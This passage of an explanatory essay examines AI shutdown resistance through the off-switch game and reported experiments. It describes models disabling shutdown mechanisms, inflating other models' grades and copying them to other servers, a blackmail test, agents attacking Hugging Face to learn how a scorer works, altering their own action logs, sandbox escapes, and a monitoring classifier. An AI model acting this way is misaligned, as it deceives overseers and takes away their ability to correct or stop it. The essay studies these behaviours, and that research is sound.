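Anything other than immediately asking for the next problem counted as a failure, even an attempt to submit early or save the answers, so the 93% and 16% failure rates include many episodes without sabotage. A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure.

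The researchers also read the reasoning Gemini generated before it acted. When it failed to comply after an advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish its main task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these failures, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. In the online discussion, a team member compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and a player might well suspect that the real puzzle is how to take the key anyway.

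Google DeepMind concluded that the behaviour looked more like accidents caused by unclear instructions than a model pursuing its own aims. The team did not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Palisade's clearest wording worked less well when the team tried it in its own set-up. Both groups had written instructions that a person would probably call clear, so a developer can't easily tell in advance whether an instruction is clear enough for a model.

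The evidence for a survival drive is weaker. In Palisade's 2025 tests, every model resisted shutdown substantially more when warned that it would never run again. But the researchers thought the models had probably recognised the scenario as fiction. Gemini complied fully when it faced replacement, which suggests that any preference for survival is too weak to outweigh a clear order.

However, the coffee robot has no survival drive either, and it would have no reason to disable its off switch after delivering the coffee. Gemini likewise resisted shutdown during the task and complied afterward. Commenters on the Google DeepMind post made this point. One argued that the models had followed the reasoning that makes staying on useful for almost any goal, and that an explicit instruction outweighed this reasoning only for now. Developers cannot list every harmful shortcut in a prompt, and training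 on longer tasks may strengthen this reasoning.

A defender of the analysis replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a sentence in the prompt can reliably make the model put shutdown first, the model is a powerful tool whose goals people can set. A model that carried its own goal from one conversation to the next would be far more dangerous. The critic answered that the goal need not persist, because staying on would still usually help the model achieve whatever new goal it had in each conversation. They disagreed mainly about whether plain-language constraints, which sometimes failed with Grok 4 in 2025, will keep working as models improve.

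Palisade's researchers prefer a third explanation, according to Live Science, which is that some models may learn to put finishing a task above following instructions carefully when developers train them by reinforcement learning to solve problems. The researchers said that only further work could show whether they were right. Their explanation is compatible with Google DeepMind's, because training could determine how a model resolves conflicting orders. It does not obviously explain why an instruction works less well in the system prompt.

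### Later models, and models protecting each other

The results of other tests on newer models are harder to explain by a drive to finish the task. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments in which computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, routine jobs at a fictional company. For example, a model might have to grade another model's work when an honest grade would lead to that model's shutdown.

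All seven models sometimes protected another model by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown mechanism or copying it to a different server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model. Nobody had asked the models to do this, and the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. A model whose only goal was to complete its assigned job would have graded the other model honestly.

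Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and in 1% when it was alone. Agrawal and colleagues had warned that tests of single agents can miss failures that appear in groups. Their agents stop deferring because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do, but there is no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its shutdown mechanism for this reason.

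Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly. It refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the model deserved an appeals process. After an open refusal, people can still decide whether to answer the objection or give the job to someone else, a decision they lose when a model falsifies a grade without their knowledge.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models acted this way. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a genuine motive to preserve other models.

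Prompt wording explains part of an earlier result. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Kahn, Google DeepMind found in March 2026 that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, which companies almost never use, the risk dropped to nearly zero.

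### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one specified weakness, and the instructions stated that it would fail if it used any other approach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its team spent six days at OpenAI.

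OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and most or all of the others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test contributed to this. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets have no solution by the permitted method. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to read their records and reject answers obtained by a forbidden method. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about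 the scorer.

METR had AI agents classify the reasons that 100 of the attackers gave in their reasoning when they joined. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. METR did not check the classifications in detail.

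The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks very rarely changed what an agent did. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% altered them in small trials. When they gave a reason, it was to deceive the scorer, not the people at OpenAI.

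Few of these agents behaved as if their own survival mattered most. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their run or ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run early after other agents pressed it. Many of the volunteers expected to fail anyway and had little to lose, but an agent trying only to raise its own score still had no obvious reason to help the others. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped.

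METR's evidence has serious limits. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR stands by its conclusions.

### Incidents at AISI and Anthropic

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what models can do with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, had an incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

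eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that these actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. They included an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project and the creation of fake online identities. None caused real harm.

It is less clear that these agents disregarded an instruction. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had set the tasks up wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and had not previously realised that models with alignment training needed explicit prohibitions. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI did not yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

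In Anthropic's own incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which can also examine records from outside the period of the incidents.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found models had exploited various configuration errors in their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run software, without compromising any outside system. The company has also added a classifier, separate from the model, that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This resembles the separate override that Carey recommended because it does not depend on the model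 complying, though it works only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

In these incidents, the agents went beyond the limits of their tasks, and nobody was watching closely enough to tell them to stop. None of the agents refused an order to shut down. An off switch would not have helped until someone knew there was a reason to use it, which was Wiener's worry in 1960.

### Lower rates, and suspicion of being tested

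Some tests show improvement. Anthropic has reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

The trend differs between companies. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Low violation rates in tests are hard to interpret because models sometimes suspect that they are being tested. A model with a low rate may respect restrictions in general or only when it suspects a test. Suppose a model breaks a restriction in 40% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 95% of the time, its measured rate will be 0.05 × 40%, or 2%. A model that broke the restriction in 2% of cases whether or not it suspected a test would get the same score but be far safer in ordinary use.

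Suspicion of being tested can also make a model look worse. When Gemini failed to comply in the maths experiment despite an advance warning, its reasoning usually showed uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Researchers therefore can't correct for suspicion by assuming that every model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use.

### What the off-switch game predicts

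In the off-switch game, R calculates Δ from its belief about what its action is worth to H. A language model calculates the probability of the next piece of text. It may have learned something that works like a belief about a user's wishes, but no one has identified a Δ inside these models. The game can predict what a language model will do only if the model behaves as R would.

Such a model should resist shutdown in the maths experiment when it has no instruction to allow it. The shutdown comes at a preset point, whatever the model is doing, so it gives no more information about the value of the next problem than the faulty fuse did. The theorem that an uncertain R will defer applies when a person considers R's proposed action before deciding whether to switch R off. The maths experiment includes no such person, so it does not test the theorem.

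An instruction to allow the shutdown should change the result, because it is evidence of what the user wants. Suppose that finishing the problems is worth 1 if she does not mind the interference and −10 if she does. R should then allow the shutdown if it estimates a more than 1 in 11 chance that she minds. An explicit instruction should raise that estimate far above 1 in 11. GPT-5 and o3 behaved accordingly, but Grok 4 mostly did not. The experiment can't show whether Grok 4 was almost certain that the user did not mean what she wrote or did not treat her words as evidence of her wishes at all.

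The off-switch game does not explain why instructions had less effect in the system prompt, why one model obeyed wording that another ignored, or why a model protected a stranger's program from deletion.

The Hugging Face attack fits the objections to the off-switch game better than it fits the game itself. The agents' instructions had made clear what OpenAI wanted. The agents were uncertain about how the scorer worked, and more uncertainty of that kind would not have made them defer to anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent can be uncertain about the wrong question. The agents also went to find the answer themselves, as Yudkowsky expected of an agent with other sources of information.

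Nor does obedience show that a model defers for the reason the theorem gives. A model that has simply learned to put stop instructions first will obey however certain it is. An agent like R will obey only while it expects the person's judgement to improve the result. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary things that matter to one explanation and not to the others:

| Change to the experiment | Agent like R | Drive to finish the task | Survival drive |
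|---|---|---|---|
| A person who has studied the next action orders the shutdown, in place of a timer | Resists less | No change | No change |
| That person has often stopped good actions by mistake | Resists more | No change | No change |
| The model has already finished its task | No reason to resist | No reason to resist | Still resists |
| Shutdown means deletion and not a pause | No change | No change | Resists more |

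Google DeepMind has tested models whose task was already finished, and the results are evidence against a survival drive. The evidence on deletion is mixed. None of the experiments described here varied the person's knowledge or reliability, the central factors in the off-switch game.

The game also gives a numerical prediction that researchers could test. They could give a model a task in which the next action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise, and a supervisor who approves or stops the action. They would tell the model how often the supervisor is wrong and vary that rate across trials. An agent like R should defer to her when her error rate is below one third and bypass her when it is higher. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.99, that threshold should fall to about 2%. A model that always follows stop instructions would defer whatever the error rate, and one intent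 on finishing would always bypass her. The test would have to look like ordinary work, because a model might behave differently if it suspected a test.

Testing Palisade's explanation would require access to the training process. Researchers could run the same shutdown test on a model before and after reinforcement learning and see whether resistance rises. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post suggested training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt, then checking whether the model still obeys an instruction to allow shutdown. Outside investigators have rarely had such access. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the agents' behaviour arose in training, and METR could not run experiments on the model behind most of the attack.
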